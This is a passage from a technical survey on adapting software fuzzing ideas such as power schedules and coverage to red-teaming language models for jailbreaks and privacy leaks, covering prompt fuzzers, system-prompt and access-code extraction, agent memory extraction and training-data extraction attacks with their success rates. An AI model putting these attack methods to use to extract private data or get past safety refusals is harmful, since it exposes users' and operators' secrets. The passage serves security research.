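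The long searches also suggest how much chance affects a single run. The 30 templates that had worked produced a weaker best template than the 47 that hadn't, for no obvious reason. MCTS-Explore's five-point lead over UCB in the original experiment is smaller than several of these differences.

### No power schedule and no coverage

GPTFuzzer generates one mutant each time it selects a seed, so its energy is always 1, and a template gets more mutants only if the fuzzer selects it more often. This is reasonable when queries are limited, because the fuzzer can choose a different seed after every mutant. Zalewski's FidgetyAFL showed that a software fuzzer can also benefit from generating fewer mutants each time it selects a seed.

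Because energy is constant, the selection rule alone determines how fuzzing effort is divided among seeds, and it uses different information from AFLFast's power schedule. UCB's n is the number of times the fuzzer has selected a seed, which corresponds to AFLFast's s(i). UCB has no equivalent of path frequency, f(i), because GPTFuzzer doesn't sort responses into kinds. UCB and MCTS-Explore also use past successes, which AFLFast leaves out by design.

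This difference could matter a lot in a search for private text. Suppose two prompts have each been selected 20 times, and half of each prompt's mutants recovered a memorised passage. One prompt's mutants keep recovering the same passage, while the other's have recovered ten different ones. UCB would give both prompts the same score. Böhme and colleagues raised the same objection to fuzzers that reward crashes.

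### PromptFuzz and hidden access codes

*PROMPTFUZZ* (Yu, Shao and colleagues, 2024), whose first author also led the work on GPTFuzzer, applied the method to prompt injection and included an extraction task. In that task, the target's instructions contain an access code and tell it not to reveal the code. The 150 sets of defensive instructions came from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players attack one another's defences. The oracle checks whether the response contains the code.

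In its preparation stage, PromptFuzz rewrites 80 human-written prompts in five ways each and tries every rewrite on 50 practice defences, which takes 20,000 queries in total. It then ranks the 80 prompts by how well their rewrites did and keeps the best 50. EcoFuzz also judges a seed by what its mutations yield. This is more useful than judging a prompt by its own success, since some of the most effective prompts PromptFuzz found came from seeds that had rarely worked themselves.

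In the main stage, PromptFuzz selects seeds by a tree search modelled on GPTFuzzer's. It favours the kinds of rewriting that have worked best, and shows the rewriting model three successful examples similar to the selected seed. It tests each mutant on the 150 defences in turn and stops once the mutant can no longer reach half the best success rate so far. If the best rate is 60%, a mutant has to beat at least 45 defences, so PromptFuzz drops a mutant that fails its first 106 tests. The number of tests a mutant gets therefore depends on its success, but each selection still produces only one mutant.

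The target was GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, and each fuzzer had up to 150,000 queries. The fuzzers' results are averages over five runs.

| Method | Best prompt's success rate | Defences beaten by any of the five best | Defences beaten by any prompt, of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 80 starting prompts | 21% | 44% | 112 |
| GPTFuzzer, adapted to injection | 35% | 62% | 120 |
| PromptFuzz | 65% | 84% | 139 |

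The last measure, which Yu and colleagues call "coverage", is close to a count of distinct leaks, because each defence protects its own secret code. It is unrelated to code coverage. PromptFuzz tripled the success rate of the best prompt but increased the number of defences beaten by only about a quarter. The starting prompts had already beaten 112 defences, and testing all of those prompts takes only 12,000 queries. A search that favours past success can greatly improve one prompt while adding much less to the number of secrets recovered.

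Yu and colleagues also removed parts of PromptFuzz one at a time. Removing the ranking of starting seeds cut the best extraction prompt's success rate from 65% to 59% and the number of defences beaten from 139 to about 135. Removing the successful examples caused the largest drop in defences beaten, to about 133, while removing early termination reduced the number by only about one. In a second task, where the attacker had to make the target print a set phrase, removing either the ranking or early termination cut the best prompt's success rate from 75% to about 41%.

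The examples affect how PromptFuzz mutates a seed, so weakening the mutations caused the largest loss of distinct leaks. Yu and colleagues didn't replace the tree search with random selection or another rule, so it's unclear whether selecting seeds by past success helps with extraction. The comparison with LeakAgent doesn't show this either.

Yu and colleagues tested PromptFuzz on system prompts by adapting six of its best extraction prompts and trying them by hand on 20 popular applications. A single prompt extracted the system prompt from 13 of them.

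### Searching an agent's memory

In *Isolated but Exposed*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to extract an agent's long-term memory, a database of records about a user. The agent automatically looks up records similar to whatever text it is processing. The attacker controls an outside tool the agent uses and tries to make the agent pass the records to that tool.

The SPORE attack uses LLM-Fuzzer to find an instruction that makes the agent hand over records. LLM-Fuzzer scores each candidate by the share of a practice database that the agent discloses over a series of tool calls. One good instruction is enough, so a selection rule that favours past success suits this part of the attack. Gao and colleagues used the same instruction for every method they compared, so their results don't show how much LLM-Fuzzer contributed.

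The attacker then has to recover as many different records as possible. Past success is a poor guide to choosing the next lookup, because each lookup returns the stored records closest to the attacker's text in an embedding space, and similar texts keep returning the same records. SPORE tracks what it has recovered and directs later lookups elsewhere. In one mode it searches outward from the edges of areas it has already found, and in the other it tries topics far from all of them. It switches modes after four lookups in a row return nothing new.

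Gao and colleagues tested this on a memory of 200 medical records. They gave the competing methods SPORE's way of delivering the instruction, so that only the choice of lookups differed. The other methods levelled off after about 100 queries, while SPORE kept finding records and had nearly twice as many after 200 queries. SPORE stalled at about 80 extractions with only the outward search and at about 100 with only the search for distant topics. With both, it reached about 180, although the main experiment reports 160 records for the same settings.

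These results are good evidence that avoiding explored areas can increase the number of distinct leaks. But SPORE benefits from a database that retrieves similar records for texts that are close together in the embedding space, so the attacker can predict which lookups will probably return something new. Text memorised in a model's weights has no such index, and two similar prompts may recover unrelated passages or nothing at all.

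### When parallel searches should share

*Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation* uses a language model to repeatedly revise an attacking agent's instructions. It runs 30 searches at once and shares findings among them, much as parallel fuzzers exchange seeds. Each test is a whole simulated interaction, so the method limits how many it runs. At each step, it tests each search's new instruction once, then tests the most promising one ten more times to check whether the result was luck.

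Each search usually learns only from its own most successful interactions. When an instruction beats the best from all earlier steps, every search learns from the five most successful interactions across the group.

Running more searches helped, especially early on, but the gains levelled off when the searches didn't share results. Sharing only when a search found a new best result got past this plateau. Sharing at every step did worse, which the researchers attribute to a loss of variety, because every search was then using the same interactions. They inferred this from the records of the runs, and the comparison covers only five scenarios, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

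Testing varied strategies without feedback didn't work well either. In preliminary experiments, the researchers generated a wide range of strategies in advance and tested them all, which was neither effective nor efficient. Jia and colleagues got a similar result when they trained ReMAS without its pool of past successes.

### Energy and rarity

A brief search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no prompt fuzzer that gives seeds more energy when their outcomes are rare, though one may exist. Shen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TEMPLATEFUZZ*, do use a rarity score, but for a different purpose. Their fuzzer mutates the chat template, the formatting that separates the speakers in a conversation, and has five kinds of mutation to choose from. Each kind gets a score for past success and for leaving the model able to answer ordinary questions, plus a bonus proportional to

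√( ln t / n )

where t is the number of rounds so far and n is how often the fuzzer has used that kind of mutation. After 100 rounds, this comes to 0.96 for a mutation used five times and 0.30 for one used 50 times. The bonus shrinks further as the search goes on, because the fuzzer gradually reduces its weight.

This is essentially UCB's second term applied to mutations. It depends on how often the fuzzer has tried each mutation, while AFLFast's f(i) counts the generated inputs that exercise path i. Shen and colleagues credit their search strategy with part of TemplateFuzz's success, but that strategy also includes a seed selection rule that relies even more on past success than GPTFuzzer's. The rule adds a template to the tree only if the template's success rate is above average, and later removes templates that stop improving.

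Other recent methods also allocate effort by success:

- *TurboFuzzLLM* (2025) stops testing a mutant after early failures. With 4,000 queries for 200 harmful requests, it succeeded on 98% of them against GPT-4o, compared with 28% for GPTFuzzer. It also changed the mutations and the selection rule, so early stopping can't take all the credit.
- *Knowledge-Driven Multi-Turn Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2026) searches over combinations of strategies. It calls this grey-box fuzzing, but it selects combinations by their past scores rather than by coverage.
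- *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) divides a limited number of attempts among a fixed set of attacks. Past success rates gave it a strong initial ranking, and feedback during the test corrected the ranking when the target or its defences had changed.

Rarity weighting would add little to a fuzzer that distinguishes only success from failure. If 990 attempts have failed and ten have succeeded, dividing energy by frequency gives a successful seed 99 times as much as a failed one, so the fuzzer favours success much as GPTFuzzer already does. If successes became more common than failures, the same rule would favour failed prompts. For rarity weighting to be more useful, a fuzzer needs finer distinctions between responses or between the model's internal reactions to prompts. *NeuronFuzz* (2026) uses these internal reactions.

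In PromptFuzz's extraction task, the fuzzer can already distinguish prompts by recording which defences each one beats. A tester could give more energy to prompts that beat defences few others have beaten, much as FairFuzz concentrates on inputs that reach rare edges. Comparing that rule with the existing tree search, using the same mutations and number of queries, would show whether the new rule recovers more than 139 of the 150 codes.

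## What can stand in for code coverage when the target is a language model?

Prompt fuzzers mostly sort attempts into successes and failures, so they have almost no information to guide them until an attempt succeeds. A software fuzzer can also use coverage. In the "bad!" example, the program rejects both "good" and "bo", but the fuzzer keeps "bo" because it gets past one more check. When a language model refuses two prompts, one may have come close to working and the other not, but the tester gets nearly the same refusal both times and can't tell which prompt came closer.

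Recording which code the model runs doesn't help, because what the model has learned is in its weights, not its code. *DeepXplore* (2017), which introduced a form of coverage for neural networks, reports that a handful of test inputs can execute every line of a network's code while activating less than 34% of its neurons, the small units that make it up.

### What a substitute needs

Coverage suits a fuzzer for several reasons. Measuring it takes little computation, since AFL adds only a few instructions at each branch. It is repeatable, because in most programs the same input always follows the same path. It is also discrete, in that an input either exercises an edge or doesn't, so the fuzzer can recognise a path it has seen before and count f(i). Finally, coverage is logically connected to bugs, because an input has to run the faulty code to trigger the bug, though running it may not be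 enough.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, add three requirements for any coverage measure. Adding a test should never lower coverage, the order of the tests shouldn't matter, and coverage should have a known maximum so that testers can tell when to stop. To show how a measure can fail, they examine NLC, which is based on how widely neurons' outputs vary. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests that give +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, although the tester has now tried more.

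NLC's designers proposed ignoring any test that lowers the value, but this makes the final value depend on the order of the tests. It is 62.5 if the tester runs the ±5 tests first and 100 if the ±10 tests come first. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered NLC by up to 10.42%. A scheduler doesn't need a known maximum, but its counts are meaningless unless the categories stay the same throughout the search.

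Four signals could take the place of coverage, and each lacks something:

| Signal | What the tester needs | Does it show progress before a leak? | Does it sort attempts into kinds? | Does it track leaks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | The model's weights | Yes, in principle | Yes | Doubtful, since it barely tracks ordinary errors |
| Learned internal score | Weights and labelled examples | Yes | No | Only if trained on leaks |
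| Embedding clusters | Prompts or responses | Rarely, since refusals look alike | Yes | Loosely |
| Partial match | The private text | Only once part of it appears | Only if the tester records which part | Yes |

### Neuron coverage

DeepXplore defines neuron coverage as the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test. The result depends heavily on the threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives a six-neuron example in which coverage is 67% with a threshold of 0 and 17% with a threshold of 0.75.

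DeepGauge, a later set of criteria, makes finer distinctions. One criterion divides the range of outputs that each neuron produced on the training data into sections, much as AFL groups hit counts, and counts how many sections the tests have reached. Others count neurons whose outputs go outside that range, or neurons that have ranked among the most active in their layer.

These measures are discrete, never fall when a tester adds a test, and have a maximum. But they are less closely tied to faults than code coverage is. Tests can't reveal a bug in code they never execute, whereas a model's errors may not depend on the neurons that earlier tests left inactive.

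#### Does higher coverage find more errors?

Early studies supported neuron coverage by showing that it rose when testers added adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make the model err. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that testing methods probably found these examples because they were designed to search for them. Adversarial examples occur throughout the space that the coverage criteria divide, so such a search will find them whether or not it increases coverage.

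Harel-Canada and colleagues tested this directly by modifying two standard attack algorithms to raise coverage, activating a wider spread of neurons. They generated 2,095 sets of test images for eight networks. Of 64 results, only two showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and the number of errors found, and 33 showed a negative correlation. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural. The study used small image and driving networks, and its results are correlations, but it tested coverage as a goal for generating inputs, which is the use that matters for fuzzing.

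Other work supports the same conclusion. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) cites several studies that found no significant correlation between coverage and the number of errors on natural inputs. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) revisits a finding by Yan and colleagues that coverage-driven testing is less effective at uncovering defects than gradient-guided search. Gradients show how small changes to an input would affect the output.

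#### Neuron coverage in language models

Some coverage criteria require too many resources to use on language models. In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) needed 5.2 terabytes to store the internal states from 8,000 queries. They ruled out the DeepGauge criteria that require each neuron's range over the whole training set, and kept five less demanding measures.

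Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, ran the most informative test on language models, because they included a control. They started with 5,000 texts that a model had classified correctly, then added either altered texts that the model got wrong or similarly altered texts that it still got right. If coverage tracks errors, the misclassified texts should raise it much more.

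The errors raised coverage barely more than the harmless alterations did, because any new text raises coverage, whether or not it reveals a problem. In decoder-only models, the type behind most chatbots, the share of neurons that had gone outside their usual range rose by 22.1 percentage points with the errors and by 21.6 with the harmless alterations. Across all the criteria, Ren and colleagues put the extra coverage from errors at 0.32%.

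Coverage can also saturate early. With a threshold of 0.25, the original 5,000 texts already covered 96.6% of the neurons in Llama-2 and practically all of those in BERT, a smaller language model. A fuzzer that kept only prompts with new coverage would soon find almost nothing to keep. Raising the threshold to 0.75 cut Llama-2's coverage to 37%, which leaves more room for new coverage but makes the result depend on a fairly arbitrary choice.

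Neuron coverage was better at measuring variety. When Ren and colleagues compared varied texts with slight rewordings of a small sample, coverage ranked the sets correctly in 44 of 56 cases. But a tester can judge the variety of prompts by comparing the texts, without access to the model's weights. Using coverage to guide the generation of new texts increased the number of adversarial examples only slightly, by 4.56% according to the paper's abstract and 3.35% according to its introduction.

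#### Coverage of safety concepts

A model's neurons respond to grammar, topic and style as well as to what red-teamers care about. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to filter out those other influences in *RACC*. They run 100 harmful prompts through the model, record the activity in its middle layers, and treat the 64 directions in which that activity varies most as safety concepts. RACC then measures how many of these concepts a set of prompts activates, how strongly, and in what combinations.

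To test RACC, Wei and colleagues started with a set of harmful prompts from the SorryBench benchmark and added other prompts. For each criterion, the table gives the average change in coverage across three models, calculated from their results.

| Prompts added | Five neuron-level measures | RACC's six measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless prompts | +21.6% | +0.8% |
| Rewordings of prompts already in the set | +7.8% | +1.7% |
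| More harmful prompts | +8.7% | +5.8% |
| Prompts that succeeded in an attack | +9.6% | +7.7% |

Adding harmless prompts would have raised a tester's score on the neuron-level measures the most. On a second benchmark, it raised these measures by 43.3%. RACC changes little when harmless prompts or rewordings are added, which makes it much more useful. But part of its advantage comes from Wei and colleagues taking the 100 calibration prompts from the same benchmark as the test prompts.

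RACC also separates harmful prompts from harmless ones much better than it separates successful attacks from other harmful prompts. The second gap is small (+5.8% versus +7.7%), but a search needs that distinction most, because an attacker already knows that its prompts are harmful and wants to know which came close to working.

For privacy, ignoring harmless-looking prompts could be a mistake. A model may complete a memorised passage when the prompt contains only the opening words and shows no harmful intent. RACC would probably give such a prompt little credit. A privacy version of RACC would need calibration prompts that had produced leaks, including harmless-looking ones.

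### A score from inside the model

*NeuronFuzz*, from August 2026, estimates how strongly the model recognises a prompt as harmful, rather than how much of the model the prompt activates. It needs only prefill, the stage in which the model processes the whole prompt before generating any tokens, so it can score a prompt without generating a response.

It builds the score in three steps:

1. It puts harmful and harmless requests into the same templates and records which neurons respond. Because the surrounding text is the same, a difference in activity should come from the request.
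2. It repeats the analysis on 100 random samples of the data and keeps only neurons that are linked to harmful requests in most of them.
3. It trains a simple classifier to combine those neurons' activity into one number between 0 and 1, called the alarm score.

Harmless requests score close to 0, plainly harmful ones score close to 1, and the useful cases are in between. In a test with 4,000 harmful requests in various templates, the prompts that DeepSeek-R1-14B refused had an average score of 0.94, and those it complied with averaged 0.56. Across ten groups of prompts sorted by score, groups with lower scores had higher success rates almost without exception, on all three models with enough successes to check.

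The alarm score therefore lets the fuzzer rank prompts that the model refuses. If one refused prompt scores 0.95 and another scores 0.7, the fuzzer can keep the second and work from it. NeuronFuzz selects seeds with MCTS-Explore, the tree search from GPTFuzzer, but rewards a low alarm score instead of a successful response.

#### How much does the score help?

The gain is largest on models that rarely fail. The researchers ran three versions of the fuzzer for 100 rounds on OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, which had complied with only 0.35% of the 4,000 test prompts:

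| Feedback | Where the fuzzer changes the prompt | Questions with a successful prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Success or failure of the response | At random | 4% |
| Alarm score | At random | 21% |
| Alarm score | Where the score is most sensitive | 99% |

Replacing the verdict on the response with the alarm score raised success from 4% to 21%. This is the closest test here of coverage-like feedback, since the fuzzer changed words at random positions in both versions. Using the score's gradients to decide which words to change raised success from 21% to 99%. Ranking prompts by the score would therefore have brought only a fraction of the benefit. Most of the improvement came from better mutations, as it did when FairFuzz identified which bytes to leave unchanged.

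The score mattered less on easier targets, where enough attempts succeed for success alone to guide the search. LLM-Fuzzer, which waits for a full response each time, found a successful prompt for 93 to 100% of questions on three other models, compared with 100% for NeuronFuzz.

NeuronFuzz needs the model's weights to read the neurons and calculate gradients. Outside testers can run it on an open model and try the resulting prompts on other models. Prompts developed on two open models worked on six proprietary or API-only models 44% of the time on average, ranging from 17% on Grok-4.5 to 85% on Gemini-2.5-Pro. Prompts that extract training data are likely to transfer less well, because a second model may never have memorised the passages that the first one leaks.

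#### What a privacy version would need

The alarm score tracks harmful intent, but a leak may not involve any. The method might carry over fairly directly to system prompts. A model that withholds its system prompt has to recognise requests for it, and a tester could look for the neurons involved by putting these requests and harmless ones into the same templates. A low score would still not guarantee a leak, because the model might invent a plausible system prompt.

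For leaks of training data, the tester would need a different contrast. Whether the model reproduces a passage depends largely on whether it has memorised it, and a request to continue an ordinary passage may trigger no safeguard in either case. Each training pair would have to use the same template, once with a passage the model is known to have memorised and once with a similar passage it hasn't. The two passages should match in subject, style and date, or the classifier might learn to recognise old news articles instead of memorised ones.

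Such a classifier should also face a harder test than telling the two groups apart, because a fuzzer needs a signal that ranks near misses well. When the NeuronFuzz researchers chose neurons with a simpler statistical ranking, the score still separated harmful from harmless prompts almost as well as the full method did (0.974 versus 0.989, where 1 is perfect). But it was worse at ranking prompts by their chance of success, and the fuzzer's success rate on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 100% to 82%. A privacy version would have to predict which of many failed prompts were closest to a leak, on passages that the classifier had not trained on.

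Even a good leak score would give each prompt only a single number. A tester could use it to tell that a leak was close, but not which passage was about to appear, so two prompts that both score 0.4 might lead to the same passage or to different ones. A power schedule that favours rare outcomes therefore couldn't use the score to count how often each passage came up. The score could replace coverage as a sign of progress, but the tester would still need a record of the passages already recovered.

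### Clusters of similar text

Text embeddings let a tester count outcomes without the model's weights. The tester embeds each response as a point, groups nearby points into clusters, and treats each cluster as a path. Then f(i) is the number of responses in cluster i, and AFLFast's formula works unchanged. Embedding a response takes much less compute than querying a large model.

The tester could cluster the prompts in the same way, but that would count what the attacker has tried rather than what the target has done. Clustering the responses avoids this problem, but refusals are so similar that they fall into one or two clusters. A prompt that nearly worked would then have the same f(i) as one that could never work.

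The model's internal states could separate refusals better. Zhou and colleagues grouped the states of a Llama-2 chat model as it processed four kinds of query: ordinary questions, paraphrases of them, harmful requests the model should refuse, and versions of those requests altered to get an answer. In an early layer, the harmful requests and their altered versions fell into the same cluster. By the final layer they had separated, while ordinary questions and their paraphrases stayed together throughout. Internal clusters can therefore reflect what the model is about to do as well as the prompt's topic. But this analysis found only three broad kinds of behaviour, far too few for a power schedule, and it requires the model's weights.

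The number of clusters is hard to choose in any version of this method. With ten clusters, two unrelated passages about medicine would probably count as the same outcome. If there were as many clusters as responses, every outcome would have a count of one, and the schedule would treat them all as equally rare. Grouping hit counts in AFL involves a similar choice, but AFL's edges come from the program, whereas in an embedding space the tester has to decide which responses count as the same kind.

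If the tester repeats the clustering as responses come in, a response may also move from one cluster to another, and the old counts no longer apply. RACC avoids this by fixing 32 cluster centres in advance from its calibration prompts, but a completely new kind of prompt then has to go into the nearest existing cluster. One of RACC's measures partly compensates by recording when a prompt is unusually far from its nearest centre. A fuzzer could use a similar rule to open a new cluster without disturbing the existing ones.

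Closeness in an embedding space is only a rough guide to what a text contains, however the tester draws the boundaries. *Less is Enough* (2026), a paper on generating varied training data, compares clusters of embeddings with features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activity down into many features, few of which are active at once. It argues that clusters only approximate which features a set of texts covers, whereas the autoencoder's features can be checked one by one. A tester could count those features as AFL counts edges, but would again need the model's weights and would still have to show that rare features are related to leaks.

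Nie and colleagues ran into this imprecision when they designed LeakAgent's reward. They first tried embedding distance as a measure of how much private text a response contained, but it scored partial matches too highly. A summary of a system prompt can be very close to the original in meaning without reproducing any of its sentences.

### Partial match with the secret

If the tester knows the private text, the most direct sign of progress is how much of it the target has revealed. LeakAgent's similarity reward measures this, so it is certain to track leaks. It also restores credit for partial progress, like the step from "b" to "ba", as soon as the target reveals a few words.

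Developers can meet this condition much more easily than outsiders can, as with LeakAgent's training. A tester who controls the system prompt can also plant a secret in it and try to recover the secret, as Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini did.

Partial match is a single number, so it has the same limitation as the alarm score. Two prompts might each recover half of a system prompt and get equal scores, even if they recovered different halves. A tester could keep track of which parts leaked by dividing the private text into sentences and recording which ones each prompt recovers. Each sentence would work like an edge in AFL's table. The fuzzer would keep any prompt that recovers a new sentence and give more energy to prompts that recover sentences that are rarely recovered. Further tests could never lower this coverage, the order of the tests wouldn't affect it, and its maximum would be the number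 of sentences. For training data, whole passages could replace sentences.

Partial match still gives no help while the target refuses everything. A tester with the weights can instead calculate how likely the target is to produce the private text after a given prompt, by multiplying the probabilities of the text's tokens. If a new prompt raises that likelihood from one in a trillion to one in a billion, that is progress, even though both prompts would get a refusal. The calculation also gives the same result each time.

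Access to a model's internals doesn't guarantee good results. PLeak, an older method, uses gradients to construct prompts that extract system prompts. In Nie and colleagues' tests on three open models, the text it recovered scored only about 0.1 for similarity to the real system prompt, where 1 is a perfect match. Human-written prompts scored between 0.45 and 0.71 on the same models, and LeakAgent, which used only the models' responses, scored between 0.72 and 0.81. The tests used system prompts that weren't in the attackers' training data, so PLeak may have fitted its prompts too closely to its training examples.

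### One prompt, several outcomes

Randomness affects any signal based on responses. A chatbot usually samples its tokens, so the same prompt can bring a refusal on one attempt and a leak on the next. Böhme and colleagues describe a check for this problem in software, a calibration stage in which AFL runs each new seed several times to see whether its path changes. Kim and colleagues note that software also has flaky tests, which give different results from one run to the next, but they are the exception there.

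With prompts, a few repeats may not be enough to reveal a leak. If a prompt produces a leak 10% of the time, a tester needs 29 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the rate is 1%, the tester needs 299. A fuzzer that tried each prompt once would discard most of the prompts that leak at such low rates and keep a few only by chance.

Randomness also distorts rules that score a seed by the variety of its results. Entropic gives more energy to a seed whose mutants do many different things. This assumes that the mutations cause the variety, but a language model can give ten different responses to the same prompt. To apply the rule fairly, a tester would first have to measure how much responses to an unchanged prompt vary, then count only the variety beyond that.

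A tester who controls the sampling can make the target always choose its most likely token, which makes most responses repeatable. But this hides leaks that appear only when the model chooses less likely tokens, and users of the deployed model may still encounter them. Signals from the prefill stage avoid this problem, because the model processes a prompt in practically the same way each time and samples nothing until it starts to answer.

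### Far fewer attempts

Nie and colleagues used 20,000 queries in their entire test of training-data extraction. AFL often runs four times as many inputs, 80,000, on one seed in about a minute. At that speed, 20,000 attempts take 15 seconds, compared with five and a half hours at one response per second. A tester can save time by sending many queries at once, but still has to pay for each one.

AFLFast's schedule would use up such a budget quickly. If a seed's energy starts at 1 and doubles each time the fuzzer selects it, 14 selections use 16,383 queries, more than four fifths of the budget. Dividing by f(i) slows this growth, but a prompt fuzzer would still need a much lower cap on energy than AFLFast's. GPTFuzzer avoids the problem by generating one mutant per selection.

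Small budgets also make counts unreliable. If the target refuses 99% of 20,000 queries, only 200 responses remain. Spread over 100 clusters, they average two each, so the difference between a cluster with one response and a cluster with three could easily be chance. Repeating prompts to check for randomness makes the shortage worse, because 20,000 queries cover just 2,000 different prompts if the tester tries each one ten times. With so few prompts, a tester would do better to count a few dozen broad kinds of outcome than to imitate AFL's table, which has 65,536 positions.

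Scoring prompts during prefill reduces the number of responses much more than it reduces the time. On GPT-OSS-20B, LLM-Fuzzer generated about 304 responses per solved question, while NeuronFuzz generated one, to confirm the result. The time per solved question fell only from 134 seconds to 73, because NeuronFuzz still runs each candidate through the model and calculates gradients. Testers who have the weights can also run the model on their own machines for as long as their budget allows. Testers with only a chat interface face the tightest query limits and have to rely on the responses, the noisiest of these signals.

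## Does rarity lead towards leaked data?

AFLFast favours rare paths because little-used parts of a program are a sensible place to look for undiscovered ones. The equivalent assumption for prompts would be that unusual responses lead to leaked text. Whether that holds depends on what the tester counts as rare. Rare wording is a poor guide to a leak, but rarely recovered passages matter a great deal to a tester who wants to recover as many as possible.

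### Almost every response is new

Millions of a program's inputs can follow the same few paths, so the number of inputs per path, f(i), varies enormously. A language model that samples its output rarely writes the same long response twice, apart from refusals and stock replies. If each distinct response counts as a path, f(i) is 1 for almost every path. AFLFast's formula then reduces to (α(i)/β) · 2^s(i), and rarity no longer affects the ranking. Grouping similar responses, for instance by embedding, makes the counts differ again, but the rare groups may still not be the ones that leak.

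A rare path in software is a real part of the program, but a rare response from a language model may be made up, and there is no limit to how many responses a model can make up. In a hypothetical example, a model gives 10,000 responses, and 100 of them contain memorised text. One memorised passage appears seven times and 93 others appear once each. The remaining 9,900 responses are made up and all different, so the only text that repeats is memorised. Of the 9,993 responses that occur only once, 93 contain memorised text, or 0.93%, compared with 1% of all responses. Selecting the rare responses therefore makes the search slightly worse in this example.

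Chatbots also repeat their refusals, so a rule that favours rare responses would move effort away from refusals. Most of that effort would go to responses that contain made-up data.

### Ranking text by how likely the model finds it

Memorised text tends to be text to which the model gives a high probability. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, used this to pick out memorised passages from a large pile of output. Their target was GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. They generated 200,000 samples of 256 tokens each and sorted them by perplexity, a measure of how much a text surprises the model:

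perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ | earlier tokens) )

Here n is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gives to each token in turn. If every token gets a probability of 1/2, the perplexity is 2, and if every token gets 1/100, it is 100. Text the model has memorized should have a very low perplexity.

Low perplexity alone was a weak test of memorisation. When Carlini and colleagues inspected 100 of the best-ranked samples, only nine were memorised. Many of the others repeated one phrase, which is easy for a language model to predict whether or not the text was in its training data. Text that counts from 1 to 100 also has low perplexity.

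To address this, they compared how easily GPT-2 predicted a text with a second measure. One version used a smaller GPT-2 model, which has less capacity to memorise, and another used zlib, a standard compression program. A repeated phrase is easy for GPT-2 to predict and for zlib to compress, while a memorised list of contact details is easy to predict but doesn't compress easily.

The zlib score divides the logarithm of a sample's perplexity by the sample's compressed size in bits. If two samples both have a perplexity of 2, but one compresses to 400 bits and the other to 4,000, the second scores a tenth as high and is the better candidate for leaked data.

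Carlini and colleagues tried several rankings on text generated from three kinds of opening. This table shows how many of 100 inspected samples were memorised under three of those rankings:

| Ranking | Ordinary sampling | Extra randomness at the start | Openings taken from web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity alone | 9 | 3 | 39 |
| Compared with the smallest GPT-2 | 41 | 42 | 58 |
| Compared with zlib | 59 | 46 | 67 |

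"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" reports 604 different memorised examples among 1,800 samples inspected across all 18 combinations of ranking and opening. OpenAI helped check these examples against the original training data. Ranking samples by comparing two measures worked much better than using perplexity alone.

This method does use rarity, but measures it outside the target. The best candidates are texts to which the target assigns high probability but which zlib compresses poorly or a small model finds improbable. AFLFast's f(i) has no such outside measure, because it counts only the target's own past behavior.

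The choice of comparison also affects which texts a tester finds. Ranking by zlib mostly turned up widely copied text such as news headlines and licences. Comparisons with the two smaller GPT-2 models turned up 13 and 10 random-looking strings, such as identifiers, while zlib turned up only one. A tester worried about private records would find the smaller models more useful, even though zlib had the higher hit rate.

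Likelihood is also less reliable for choosing between close alternatives. *Bag of Tricks for Training Data Extraction from Language Models* (2023) generated several continuations of a text and ranked them by perplexity. The true continuation didn't consistently have the lowest perplexity, and adding zlib to the ranking helped only slightly. A likelihood score can shorten the list of responses to check, but the tester still needs an oracle to confirm each leak. Computing the score also requires the model's token probabilities, which many chat services don't show.

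### Unusual routes to familiar text

A response can start in an unlikely way and continue with text the model knows well. Carlini and colleagues tried to exploit this by adding the randomness shown in the table's middle column. They began each sample at a temperature of 10 and lowered it to 1 over the first 20 tokens. Keeping the temperature high throughout would have made the model stray from a memorised passage soon after starting it. LeakAgent does something similar with the attacker's prompts rather than the target's output.

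From the same number of inspected samples, random openings led to 140 different memorised examples, while ordinary sampling led to 191. Openings of five to ten tokens from real web pages led to 273. The web openings were also varied, but they resembled the training data, which seems to have mattered more than being unusual.

The best support for AFLFast's assumption comes from an attack on ChatGPT in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023). With ordinary prompts, only 0.02% of the tokens in ChatGPT's output belonged to copied strings of at least 50 tokens. The attack pushed the model out of its usual chat style and made it emit training data about 150 times as often as earlier attacks had, though much of the output was still nonsense.

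Nasr and colleagues then took the 1,000 longest passages they had recovered and gave ChatGPT everything but the last 50 tokens of each. It completed only 3.5% of them exactly, although it had written all of them before. A related OpenAI model with less chat training completed 75%. The passages were still in ChatGPT's weights, but ordinary prompting rarely extracted them.

A fuzzer that sorted responses by broad style into only a handful of groups would have had a rare group to follow here, because most replies to ordinary prompts read like a chatbot's. But the attack worked on one model from 2023, and Nasr and colleagues found no other production model vulnerable to it, so it doesn't show that unusual behaviour generally leads to leaks.

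*Exploiting the Shadows* (Zhou, Zhang and Zhang, 2025) describes a similar pattern for private text in documents that the target retrieves to answer a question. When the target's most likely reply is a refusal, one of its less likely first words may still lead into a copy of a hidden document. The target tends to be more confident when copying than when writing new sentences, and Zhou, Zhang and Zhang trained a classifier to recognise the difference. Since the documents are part of the target's input, this confidence may come from copying rather than memorisation.

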